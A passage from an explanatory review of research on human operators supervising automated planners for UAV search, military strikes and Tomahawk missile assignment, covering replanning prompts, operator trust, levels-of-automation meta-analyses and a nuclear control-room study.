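Some of what an operator knows would be difficult to put in a formula. Jason Ryan, who worked on the system, gives an example in MIT News. A person running the deck might bring a pilot in early if the pilot has a history of shaky landings, to leave time for a second attempt.

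### Steering a search for a missing person

The carrier studies show what can happen when a planner lacks information. In the search-and-rescue study *Sliding Autonomy for UAV Path-Planning* (Lin and Goodrich, 2015), the planner had the same maps as its users, so they could help only by finding a better path. The study also compares guided planning with two planners working alone, one much stronger than the other.

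Twenty-six students each planned one-hour UAV flights in two scenarios. A map showed where a missing person was most likely to be. In the harder scenario, which came from a real search for an elderly couple in Virginia, a second map showed where vegetation would make people difficult to spot. A path's score was the total probability of finding the person along the way, as a percentage of the highest total any participant achieved in that scenario.

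Students used three methods: flying the route by hand at high speed, piecing it together from standard patterns such as spirals, and guiding the planner. To guide it, they chose where a stretch of the flight should end and used a slider to set how many minutes it should take. The screen immediately showed the path the planner would choose. The planner had to head fairly directly for the endpoint when it had little time, but could explore on the way when it had more. Students approved one stretch at a time until they had used up the hour.

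Guided paths averaged 94.6%, compared with 72.8% for patterns and 59.4% for manual flight. Students rated guiding the planner as no more work than using patterns and less work than flying by hand. The planner alone scored 96.1% in the easier scenario and 78.3% in the harder one, beating the average student who planned without it in both. Most students who guided the planner scored higher than it did alone, as the next table shows.

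| Path planned without the students | Guided students who beat it, easier scenario | Guided students who beat it, harder scenario |
|---|---|---|
| By the planner alone | 23 of 26 | 24 of 26 |
| By a slower, stronger planner alone | 23 of 26 | 7 of 26 |
| By the original planner with one endpoint chosen by a person | 2 of 26 | 4 of 26 |

The stronger planner took paths from several fast planners and spent extra time improving them. In the harder scenario, it beat the average student-guided plan by about five percentage points. The students' guidance there had mostly made up for limited computing time, so it lost its advantage once the computer had more time. Lin and Goodrich conclude that better path planning might matter more than letting people interact with the planner.

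A little human guidance still helped the original planner a lot. With a single endpoint, its best of three tries scored 99.5% in the easier scenario and 98.6% in the harder one. Most students gave it more guidance and did worse. However, Lin and Goodrich do not explain who chose the endpoint or how. If they chose it themselves, they knew the planner far better than the students did. They also did not give the stronger planner an endpoint, so we don't know whether guidance would have improved it too.

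Some students ended up working against the planner. They would set an endpoint in one area and get a path that kept the vehicle somewhere else most of the time, because that path scored higher. Fewer than half said they had tried letting the planner plan the whole route. Doing so first would have given them a good path to fall back on and a score to beat.

The experiment probably understates what a real searcher could add, because the students received no new evidence during their five minutes of planning. If a ground team finds a piece of the missing person's clothing, a searcher can immediately set an endpoint there, while a planner with an outdated map will keep following that map however long it computes.

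### Stronger planners in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on planners mostly aims to improve the software's own results. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) keeps the two steps of the OPS-USERS auction but has vehicles bid on groups of nearby tasks, because the older algorithm treats tasks as independent. A vehicle already crossing the map for one task can then take nearby tasks into account. This might reduce the need for an operator to correct a poor division of work, but the planner would still have no information about a target that isn't on its map.

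Planners based on language models could change more of the operator's role. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns a single instruction in ordinary language into a reconnaissance mission for several UAVs. An operator might be able to tell such a planner that a boat is likely to reach the harbor at noon, which operators could not express through the five priorities in OPS-USERS. The operator would still supply this fact but might no longer need to rework the plan around it.

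The user studies of these newer systems address different questions from the one Cummings and colleagues asked. For *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with experience in drones or robotics watched recordings of UAVs carrying out tasks and chose the system they preferred. They generally favored the new language-model system, though less so on long, complex tasks, where it was slow to respond. They did not guide the UAVs, so we can't tell from their choices what guidance would have added. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators run search-and-rescue simulations with and without a software adviser, which measures what software adds to a person's work. *UAV-SwarmAgent* leaves its user study of planning time, workload and error detection for later.

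These studies therefore do not show whether the human contribution has shrunk. The best evidence that it can shrink is still Lin and Goodrich's harder scenario, in which 24 of 26 students who gave guidance beat the original planner but only 7 beat the stronger one.

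## Replanning prompts, operator agreement and trust

Reviewing a plan takes time, whether or not the operator improves it. If operators review new plans too rarely, vehicles may keep following an outdated schedule. Constant reviewing leaves less time to identify targets and may repeatedly pull vehicles away from useful work. Researchers at MIT used the OPS-USERS test bed to study how often operators should replan and why some intervene much more than others.

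Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, prompted operators to review a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. If the planner had a better-scoring schedule at the end of an interval, a button turned green and an alert sounded. The planner could have offered new plans every few seconds, but the researchers held them back to control workload. Operators could also replan whenever they liked.

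In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) measured workload as the share of the mission that operators spent busy. More frequent prompts to replan increased workload and lowered mission performance, but operators generally could not wait the full 120 seconds between plans. At least a third ignored the prompts, and about 35% found the planner frustrating.

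### Reviewing a plan and accepting it

Operators who replanned when prompted performed better and were less busy than those who ignored the prompts. Cummings and colleagues concluded that operators who ignore the prompts and replan rapidly on their own increase their workload and keep the vehicles from working at full capacity.

In these experiments, replanning means opening the screen that compares a new plan with the current one. Agreement with the automation depends on whether operators open this screen when prompted, not on whether they accept the plans, so it doesn't indicate automation bias. An operator who opened the screen at every prompt but rejected every plan would count as agreeing. One who ignored the prompts, opened the screen at other times and accepted every plan unchanged would count as disagreeing. The nine participants whom researchers compared with an obedient operator,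 for example, followed the prompts but still changed some of the plans.

The operators' own behavior determined which group they were in, so the difference between the groups doesn't show that ignoring prompts harms performance. People with video game experience tended to follow the prompts more and to perform better. They may have been quicker with the interface, which would have given them time to answer prompts and raised their scores. Poor performance was also associated with negative attitudes toward UAVs. And an operator who has fallen behind will miss prompts, so poor performance could cause disagreement. To test whether ignoring prompts harms performance, researchers could let a randomly chosen half of the participants open the planning screen only when prompted, and see whether they scored higher than the rest.

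An operator who ignores the prompt schedule will probably replan less often than the software suggests when prompts come every 30 seconds, but more often when they come every 120 seconds.

The evidence against very frequent replanning is stronger, because the researchers set the intervals themselves. Some of the harm doesn't depend on workload, because even with the obedient operator, who spent almost no time on each plan, the vehicles covered more ground when new plans came less often.

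### Letting operators choose the interval

Because many people had ignored the fixed prompts, Clare and colleagues added an on-screen dial that let operators set the interval between prompts to anything from 1 to 360 seconds, or turn the prompts off. Twenty-nine people who had already practiced on OPS-USERS each completed three 15-minute missions, with initial prompt intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions.

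The researchers summarized an operator's choices by averaging the intervals, weighting each by how long it was in effect. For example, an interval of 30 seconds for five minutes followed by one of 90 seconds for ten minutes gives an average of 70 seconds.

| Starting interval | Operators who never changed it | Median of the operators' average intervals | Median interval at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
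| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 93 seconds | 69 seconds |

Operators tended to stay near the starting interval they were given, but it made no significant difference to how often they opened the planning screen on average (p = .466) or to how busy they were (p = .318). Clare and colleagues concluded that operators had used the dial to keep their workload steady.

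Mission results still differed. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the prompts started at 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when the prompts started at 45 seconds (p < .001 for each measure). This is puzzling because neither workload nor the average rate of replanning had changed. Perhaps frequent alerts distracted operators even when they didn't respond. The scenarios could also be responsible. Each operator flew three scenarios, which the researchers considered similar in difficulty, but they do not say whether each one appeared equally often with each interval. If the 30-second prompts always came with the scenario whose targets were hardest to find, the results would look the same.

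In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere, Clare and Cummings report that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking. A new plan can presumably send the armed UAV to a hostile target sooner, but it may take another vehicle away from a target it was watching. If so, the best rate of replanning depends on whether destroying targets or tracking them matters more.

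### The most successful operators intervened more

Some operators may intervene more than others because they have less trust that the planner will serve the mission's goals. In *Mixed-Initiative Strategies for Real-time Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Macbeth and Cummings (2012) analyzed how operators worked with scheduling software in two experiments. They also tested such a system outdoors with real vehicles, where uncertain conditions and vehicle failures affected the results. Clare later cited this work as evidence that trust changes during a mission and that operators with too little trust can spend too long adjusting the schedule.

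Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, found that more intervention could also be associated with better results. The data came from the 60 missions in Clare and colleagues' experiment on adjustable priorities. Clare used a statistical grouping method to identify the 11 missions with the highest area coverage and the 26 with the lowest.

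In the high-coverage missions, operators created more search tasks (p < .001) and reviewed plans more often (p = .003), but spent less time on each review (p = .022). They were not significantly busier. They were also less satisfied with the planner's schedules (p = .007), which Clare took as a sign of lower trust.

However, operators rated their satisfaction after the mission, so the ratings don't show that low trust came before the interventions. An operator who has spent 20 minutes correcting a planner has seen many of its faults, so the interventions may have caused the dissatisfaction.

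### A model of trust, intervention and workload

Clare used these patterns to build a simulation model that calculates, moment by moment, how an operator's trust and actions affect the area covered. Its main loop works as follows.

1. The operator begins with an expectation of how fast the vehicles should cover new ground, and notices their actual speed after a delay.
2. The model calculates the gap between the two as a share of the expected speed. If the operator expects 4 map cells per second and sees 3, the gap is 25%.
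3. A larger gap gradually lowers trust.
4. With less trust, the operator creates more search tasks.
5. The search tasks speed up coverage, which narrows the gap and restores some trust.

A second loop can undo this correction. The operator's expectations gradually shift toward how the vehicles are performing, so an operator who watches a slow search for long enough starts to see it as normal and stops trying to improve it.

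The third loop represents overload. The model adds up the time an operator spends on required work, search tasks and plan reviews. For example, an operator might spend 20% of the time on required work and, every two minutes, create four search tasks at 3 seconds each and review four plans at 10 seconds each. The search tasks and reviews take 52 of the 120 seconds, or 43%, so the operator is busy 63% of the time. Two more reviews would raise this to 80%. Above about 70%, the model sharply reduces the benefit of the operator's work, and at 100% the benefit is zero. As the benefit shrinks, coverage slows, trust falls, and the operator works even harder to little effect.

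Faster reviews may explain how the most successful operators could review more plans without being much busier. If each review takes 6 seconds instead of 10, six reviews keep the operator in the example busy only 60% of the time.

In the model, only search tasks improve coverage. Plan reviews use up the operator's time but don't directly affect the search, so the model can't show whether frequent reviews produce better schedules or disrupt good ones.

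### Where the operator's contribution comes from

The map has 4,150 cells. At any moment, the rate at which the vehicles cover new ground is

(*a* + *h*) × the share of cells not yet searched

Here *a* is the speed of the search without guidance, in cells per second, and *h* is what the operator adds or takes away. If both stay constant, the share of the map covered after *t* seconds is

1 − *e*^(−(*a* + *h*)*t*/4150)

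To find *a*, Clare ran a mission with an obedient operator who created no search tasks. The vehicles covered 56.2% of the map, and the best-fitting value of *a* was 2.9 cells per second. Clare then estimated *h* for the other missions. The last column below shows the constant-speed formula's result after 20 minutes.

| Missions | Search tasks per two minutes | Operator's contribution (*h*) | Area actually covered | Area by the formula |
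|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low coverage | 2.38 | −0.5 | 53.2% | 50% |
| All 60 | 2.90 | 0.7 | 61.7% | 65% |
| High coverage | 4.42 | 2.0 | 76.6% | 76% |

From these figures, Clare drew a curve on which operators who create fewer than about 2.5 search tasks every two minutes do worse than the planner alone. An operator who creates none is near the bottom of the curve, where *h* is −1 and the formula gives coverage of about 42%, but the obedient operator created none and covered 56.2%. Too few search tasks therefore can't be the whole reason that the low-coverage group did worse than the planner alone. These operators may have made harmful changes to the schedule, or some may have been unlucky, as one would expect in a group chosen for its low scores.

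### Fitting and testing the model

Clare fitted the model to the average behavior in each group by adjusting quantities such as initial trust and how quickly it changed. The simulated area coverage matched the data closely, with *R*² values of at least .977, where 1 is a perfect match. A close match is fairly easy to get here, because coverage always rises and then levels off, and even the constant-speed formula comes within about three percentage points of the final figures. The model matched operators' actions over time much less well, with *R*² values from .01 to .40 for search tasks and no higher than .04 for plan reviews. Nobody had measured trust during these missions, so the fit can't confirm that trust drove the behavior.

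Clare next applied the model to an experiment in which 31 people had twice as many targets to find and vehicles that moved five times as fast. Operators were busy more than 70% of the time for almost the whole ten-minute mission when prompted every 30 seconds, but only briefly when prompted every 45 seconds. Performance did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and the model reproduced this. Clare took the result as support for the overload loop.

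But the model would have predicted nearly equal area coverage even without an overload loop. Clare estimated that the vehicles in this experiment searched 30 cells per second without guidance. By the formula above, they would cover almost 99% of the map in ten minutes. An operator can add at most 2 cells per second in the model, which would raise coverage by less than half a percentage point.

The last set of data came from a different test bed, where pairs of people monitored 24 simulated robots searching a building for victims. The robots searched by themselves, but a person could take manual control of one robot at a time. People did this more in later trials, and many complained that the software sent robots back to places they had already explored. Those who took control the least found the fewest victims. Those who took control the most found no more victims than the middle group and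 felt more time pressure.

This fits the idea that intervention helps up to a point. However, people also had to take control of a robot to mark a victim, so finding more victims would increase manual control even if steering the robots did not help the search.

### Changing trust before the mission

Clare tried to change operators' trust in the planner, because fitting a model to old data can't establish that trust affects performance. The 48 participants were students and researchers at MIT. After training, one group read six comments from earlier users who had found the planner fast, smart and easy to use, another read six comments from users who thought it made poor decisions, and a third read no comments. Everyone then completed two 20-minute missions and rated their trust every two minutes. *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*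 also presents this work.

The model predicted that the complaints would increase area coverage, because less trusting operators would do more to correct a planner with known weaknesses. Predicted coverage was 68.6% for operators who read complaints, 62.7% for those who read nothing and 60.3% for those who read praise.

Reading praise raised trust before the missions. People who had read it gave trust ratings about 14% higher than those who had read nothing (p = .010) and 21% higher than those who had read complaints (p = .002). Complaints did not significantly lower trust compared with no comments. By the end of the experiment, trust no longer differed significantly between the groups (p = .371), perhaps because everyone had seen the planner at work.

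Area coverage did not differ significantly among the three groups. The only significant difference in mission performance was in wrongly destroyed targets. Operators destroyed a friendly target, or one their orders protected at the time, in 14 of the 96 missions, and people who had read complaints ran 11 of those missions. Clare's p-value of .002 is hard to interpret because the test seems to have included only the 14 missions with a mistake. If the groups were equal in size, though, the difference was large, with mistakes in 11 of 32 missions for people who had read complaints and 3 of 64 for everyone else.

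Workload may partly explain the mistakes. People who had read complaints took 61% longer to answer one chat question and 46% longer on another than people who had read praise, although three other measures of spare attention showed no significant difference. Constantly checking a planner may leave less attention for the orders about which targets to attack. But the complaints didn't measurably lower trust below that of people who had read nothing, so it is uncertain whether distrust caused the mistakes.

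### Gamers and other participants

Clare did find the expected benefit among people who often played computer or video games, who were more inclined to trust the planner too much. In this group, those who had read complaints performed 10% better than those who had read praise. Clare concluded that the model accurately predicted the effect of changing trust.

That conclusion depends heavily on one subgroup. None of Clare's five advance hypotheses concerned gamers, and dividing 48 people into three groups and then into gamers and others leaves few people in each comparison. When there are several subgroups, one may show a sizable difference by chance. A new experiment that recruited only frequent gamers and assigned the comments at random would be a much better test.

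The result also complicates the earlier finding that gamers followed the prompts more and performed better. If gamers tend to trust the planner too much, they may have performed better because of their skill with the interface and in spite of their willingness to follow the prompts.

### Useful correction and disruption

Frequent intervention seems most useful when operators create search tasks, which can send a vehicle to a promising area beyond the planner's short search horizon. In the priming experiment, operators covered more of the map than the obedient operator in 80 of the 96 missions, averaging 63.0% compared with 56.2%. This advantage may not extend to every goal. When Clare grouped the earlier 60 missions by targets found instead of area covered, none of the operators' actions differed significantly between the best and worst missions.

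The case for frequent plan reviews is weaker. Prompts every 30 seconds were associated with worse results in two experiments and no better results in a third. Frequent reviews take up operators' time and may slow the search even when operators aren't overloaded.

Operators in the high-coverage missions did review plans often, but they were creating many search tasks. Each new task needed a place in the schedule, so the software encouraged them to replan after adding one. It also alerted them only when a new plan scored at least 5% better than the current one, not at fixed times. Their reviews were therefore more likely to have a purpose. Designers might do better to link prompts to new tasks or large improvements than to fixed times, but these experiments did not compare the two kinds of prompt directly.

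## Pooled studies and the dispute over levels of automation

Most experiments on missile and UAV replanning are too small to settle much by themselves. The MAUVE simulation, for example, tested three people on each display. A meta-analysis can help by combining many experiments to see whether the same pattern recurs across tasks and laboratories. To combine unlike tasks, researchers need a common measure of how much the software did. They usually rank designs by some version of the levels of automation, but human factors researchers have long disputed whether such rankings predict anything outside the laboratory.

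### Ranking 18 experiments

The dispute centers on a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published in 2014. They searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onward, asked colleagues for unpublished reports, and kept 18 experiments that compared at least two amounts of automation. These included MAUVE, a UAV routing experiment by Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009), and studies of air traffic control, process control and other work.

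Onnasch and colleagues ranked the designs by "degree of automation", which combines levels of automation with four stages of a task: gathering information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A design has a higher degree if the software does more at the same stage or continues to a later one. This rule can't rank software that analyzes information thoroughly against software that takes over a later stage but does less at the earlier ones. They wrote that none of the 18 experiments posed this problem, but MAUVE seems to pose it. Its level 6 display fired weapons automatically but left out the scheduling recommendations of its level 4 display.

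Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the results too, treating designs as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose people do significantly better with the most automated of three designs than with the other two, which don't differ. Two of the three pairs follow the predicted order and one is a tie, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. If all three designs differed in the predicted order, tau would be 1. If none differed, the researchers entered 0. They then averaged the correlations across experiments.

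| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the software worked | 16 | .51 | < .001 |
| Performance after the software broke down | 9 | −.34 | .031 |
| Performance on a second task while the software worked | 8 | .29 | .042 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −.24 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and, less clearly, with lower workload. It was also associated with poorer situation awareness and worse performance after the automation failed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare this trade-off to felling trees, because taller trees fall harder.

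The result for routine performance is the most secure. Thirteen of the 16 experiments showed a trend, and 12 of those favored more automation. If each trend were equally likely to go either way, at least 12 of the 13 would favor more automation about once in 600 times. However, journals may be more willing to publish a benefit than a failure to find one, which could exaggerate this consistency.

The other results are less certain. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, and only routine performance would stay below .05. Workload ratings fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no trend in four.

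### What the ranks leave out

Designers need to know the size of an effect, but ranks discard it, so two aids could produce exactly the same correlations even if wrong advice did much more harm with one than with the other. Suppose the first aid's recommendation raises accuracy by 4 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 30 when it is wrong. That aid is worth having if it is wrong less than 4/34, or about 12%, of the time. If the second aid offers the same gain but its wrong advice lowers accuracy by only 10 points, the limit rises to 4/14, or about 29%.

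Kendall's tau also measures how steadily scores rise or fall. In MAUVE's harder scenario, average scores were lowest at level 4 and highest at level 6, but the meta-analysis records this experiment as a zero. The UAV routing experiment was the only one of the 16 in which routine performance got worse with more automation (a correlation of −.82). UAV software designers might learn more from the reasons for these two exceptions than from the average.

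Failure in the pooled experiments also differs from the kind that matters most in replanning. The figure for performance after a breakdown comes from experiments in which the software stopped working and people had to do the task by hand. In replanning, the more common worry is a planner that keeps running and proposes a bad plan. Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, and combined it with direct tests of what people knew. The planted-error experiments on missiles and UAVs therefore correspond most closely to the situation awareness result in the last row of the table, which only just reached significance.

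Pooling experiments on a single task avoids some of these problems. Vasta and Biondi's (2025) meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, covers only partly automated driving, where individual studies had also disagreed about workload. When every participant drives a car, differences between tasks explain less of the disagreement. Replanning experiments would be harder to combine, even with each other, because one measures the share of correct missile choices, another the area searched and a third the targets destroyed.

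### The boundary between analysis and choice

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for features that might explain why the trade-off was stronger in some experiments. They singled out six that compared software that helped people analyze information with software that also recommended or selected an action. In those six experiments, the correlation with routine performance rose to .68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −.90.

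They suggested that people who choose actions themselves understand the situation better, which they need to do if the software stops working. They advised that operators keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions when breakdowns are a serious concern. They were skeptical of the common advice to prefer medium levels of automation, because they found no level below which automation had benefits without drawbacks.

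The −.90 correlation is much less secure than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey, Onnasch and a colleague. Their correlations were −.82 and −1. The researchers also found the boundary by searching results they already had, so it needs a test on new data.

It is also hard to say where analysis ends and action selection begins in missile retargeting. The Tomahawk decision matrix showed which missiles could reach a new target. That could count as analysis, because reachability is a fact about each missile, or as a low level of action selection, because the matrix lists options. The experiment's results are evidence about the boundary only if the plain matrix counts as analysis, because only then does adding a ranking cross it.

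### A test in a nuclear control room

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study the operation of nuclear plants and other complex processes, doubted that the pooled results applied to such work. They noted in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments had participants other than students.

| Experiment | Participants | Correlation with routine performance | Correlation with situation awareness |
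|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) | Military personnel new to the task | −.82 | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell (2007), using MAUVE | Military personnel, officer trainees and students | 0 | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | Airline pilots | 1 | Not included |

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there was little evidence for the trade-off in complex work. This describes the table fairly, but a zero means only that an experiment found no significant difference, and the MAUVE experiment was too small to detect any but the largest differences. The pilots in the last row, who worked in a realistic simulator, showed the full predicted benefit.

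*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) then reported a test with eight licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews used software that guided them through operating procedures at four degrees of automation, starting from manual work. In each scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close a second valve to stop the loss of coolant.

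Situation awareness improved as the software did more (p = .01), although it had been predicted to decline. Neither workload nor the crews' handling of the fault changed significantly. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex ones.

### The reply and the answer to it

Wickens and colleagues welcomed the use of real operators but replied that the study had not properly tested the trade-off. Their main objection was that the failure was in the valve rather than the procedure software. Software that helps a crew manage faults might well help more when it does more. To test the prediction, the researchers would have had to shut the software down or make it suggest a wrong step.

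This objection is reasonable, but the two kinds of failure are not entirely separate. The stuck valve also kept the software from going on to its next step, so the crews did have to cope with an aid that had reached its limits. Automated mission planners can fail in a similar way. If a faulty sensor reports more fuel than a UAV has, the planner may calculate correctly and still send the UAV somewhere it can't return from. An operator has to catch that plan whether or not it counts as a failure of the planner.

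Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of plant readings, and the study's researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. An operator might know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether it is open. In a Tomahawk strike, the equivalent would be knowing that fuel matters but not which missile is running low. The objection weakens the study's most striking result, since the improvement may have been in general understanding of the plant rather than in awareness of its current state.

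The crews said they felt more out of touch with the process as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. They also pointed out that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its costs. They added that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference in handling the fault.

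Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and maintained their conclusion. With data from two more scenarios, the effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = .78 and p = .70). This makes a large effect less likely, but the p-values alone don't show how large an effect could have gone undetected. The crews may also have learned what to look for from the repeated valve faults, although some never found the solution.

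The control-room study is good evidence that more automation does not always make experts worse at handling a fault. It can't show how experts would respond to software that breaks down or gives wrong advice. Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the trade-off applies to complex work is still an open question.

### Levels as a guide for designers

In 2012, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy as a basis for design. Its task force objected that levels draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator, and that they imply a vehicle works at a single level. A vehicle performs many functions at once, and the division of work between computer and operator can change during a mission. The task force wanted designers to state which decisions the computer would make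 in each phase of the mission.

Several airlines had a similar experience, according to a US Federal Aviation Administration report that Jamieson and Skraaning quote. Their first policies arranged cockpit automation in a strict hierarchy of levels. They dropped the hierarchy because pilots can turn on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other systems separately and in many combinations. The revised policies let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. UAV software is also hard to fit into a single hierarchy when it automates routing, task allocation and weapons separately.

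David Kaber, who had developed a well-known scale with Mica Endsley, criticized levels of automation but wanted to keep them. Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber accepted that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results and that the underlying models might not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Kaber proposed more finely divided levels based on better data, and argued against discarding the existing ones before a replacement was available.

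Jamieson and Skraaning rejected this reasoning. They doubted that more detail would fix predictions that had failed in simpler form, and thought the lack of an alternative was a poor reason to keep them. They also listed design problems that levels of automation don't help solve, such as whether an operator should deal with many automated agents or with a single one that represents them all. Designers of multi-UAV systems face this choice. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach, arguing that simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could each meet some of Kaber's concerns.

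Other defenders treat levels only as a vocabulary for describing designs. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke use them to argue that tools meant to support a decision often automate it unintentionally, leaving the person who was supposed to decide as a passive supervisor. A scale used this way only needs to describe that change, so its failure to predict performance matters less.

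Van Tuijn and colleagues developed such a vocabulary in 2026 for naval crews supervising uncrewed boats. They started from an eight-level NASA scale and named each level. At level 4, "task delegation", the software proposes tasks and a person selects among them. At level 6, "goal delegation", a person sets goals, and the software generates tasks and begins carrying them out.

They built an interface for each of these two levels and showed both to two experts in naval operations, using a scenario that became steadily more urgent. The experts preferred different levels in different situations. Van Tuijn and colleagues then designed a mixed version, in which the software gathers and interprets most of the information but has less freedom to decide and act. Two more experts evaluated it and also favored different levels for different steps. Four experts' opinions can help improve a design, but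 they don't show that crews would perform better with it.

The mixed design has a mode for safety-critical actions called "human-approved execution", but the fuller description says the software acts after a person approves or after a visible countdown expires. If the countdown expires while the operator is busy elsewhere, the action goes ahead without approval. On the older ten-level scale, this is management by exception, level 6, but van Tuijn and colleagues place it at level 4 on their scale. A reader who relied on the mode's name, or compared the two scales by number, would misunderstand who had authorized the action.

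### Replanning results with the numbers removed

Most of the evidence on missile and UAV replanning would still hold without numbered levels of automation. The findings on ranked missiles, computer-generated routes and added search tasks depend on what the software proposed and what the operator could change, and a designer can look for these features in a new system.

Management by consent can also be compared with management by exception without numbered levels, and a level number can hide important differences. Two systems at level 6 could work very differently if one gave the operator 15 seconds to veto an action and the other gave five minutes.

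Some results do depend on ranking the levels of automation. The pooled correlations cannot be calculated without ranks. The US Air Force finding that people worked faster when two linked tasks had matching levels also depends on "high" meaning much the same for allocating tasks as for planning routes. Researchers could avoid this assumption by describing who made the selections in each step, but the finding would then apply only to the settings they tested.

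Researchers could test the proposed boundary between analysis and choice on missile retargeting without using a scale of automation levels. One group of operators would use a matrix that showed only the available missiles, and another would also see a ranking. Partway through the strike, the researchers would switch off both aids and have everyone work from the raw missile data. If Onnasch and colleagues are right, the group with the ranking would do worse after that because it had less practice comparing missiles. The Tomahawk experiments tested wrong recommendations, but none removed the software during a strike.

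## Planning software in service and in military trials

Evidence about planning systems in service comes from exercise records, demonstrations, accident inquiries and officials' statements. The people involved are professionals working on problems that nobody has simplified for a laboratory. But this evidence seldom shows what the same people would have done without the software, because a navy can't switch off a planning aid halfway through a real strike to find out, as a researcher can in a simulation.

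### Assigning Tomahawk missions to ships

The US Navy plans a Tomahawk strike in stages. Planners first prepare targets and routes. An officer called the Tomahawk strike coordinator then decides which ship or submarine takes each task, and its weapon control system selects the individual missiles. The laboratory task of matching missiles to missions combined parts of the last two stages.

*Optimizing Assignment of Tomahawk Cruise Missile Missions to Firing Units* (Newman, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2009) describes software for the coordinator's job. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a destroyer and a cruiser, each carrying four missiles in one group of launch cells that can power up only one Tomahawk at a time. Two tasks have the same launch time, so each ship must take one. Task 1 can use a type T1 or T2 missile, but T2 is preferable because T1 has abilities the task doesn't need.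 Task 2 requires a T1.

| | Destroyer | Cruiser |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles at the start | T1, T1, T2, T3 | T1, T2, T2, T3 |
| Left if the destroyer takes task 1 | T1, T1, T3 | T2, T2, T3 |
| Left if the cruiser takes task 1 | T1, T2, T3 | T1, T2, T3 |

Both plans carry out the strike with one T1 and one T2. After the first plan, the two remaining T1s are on the same ship and can't launch together, and neither can the two remaining T2s. After the second plan, the ships can still launch two T1s or two T2s together. A person can see this difference with two ships and two tasks, but not with eight ships and a hundred tasks.

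The software ranks eight goals, which the researchers drew from interviews with coordinators, their commanders and senior officials. The first is to leave as few missile requirements unfilled as possible. Lower goals include sparing ships that are busy with other duties, using missiles from ships about to leave the region, evening out the missiles left on the others, and keeping a good mix for the next strike. One version of the software finds the best result for the first goal, holds it fixed, then improves the second as far as that allows, and so on down the list. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that this can rule out accepting a slight loss on a high goal for a large gain on a lower one, even when that would be sensible. They suggest allowing results on the higher goals to worsen by a set fraction.

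They also wrote a fast heuristic. It keeps tasks, ships and missiles in queues ordered by priority, makes assignments from the queues, and reorders them as it goes. It occasionally starts again in case its early assignments were poor.

### Software plans and coordinators' plans

The researchers tested both methods on 13 problems recorded at two US Third Fleet exercises, where coordinators had made the plans by hand. The exact method filled every missile requirement in all 13 problems, taking at most about a minute and a half. The heuristic also filled them all, in eight seconds or less. The coordinators left requirements unfilled in 10 of the 13, as many as 11 in one problem.

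The coordinators' plans were also worse than the exact plans on the lower goals. The average gap ranged from 5% to 49% on four of them and reached 460% on evening out the remaining missiles. The 460% figure exaggerates the difference because the best possible unevenness score was below 3 in several problems, so even a modest gap produced a large percentage.

The heuristic was also weak at keeping a good mix of missiles for the next strike. Its published scores on this goal average about 24% below the best possible, while the coordinators' average gap was 29%. If Newman and colleagues calculated the coordinators' gap in the same way, the heuristic was only slightly better than people at this.

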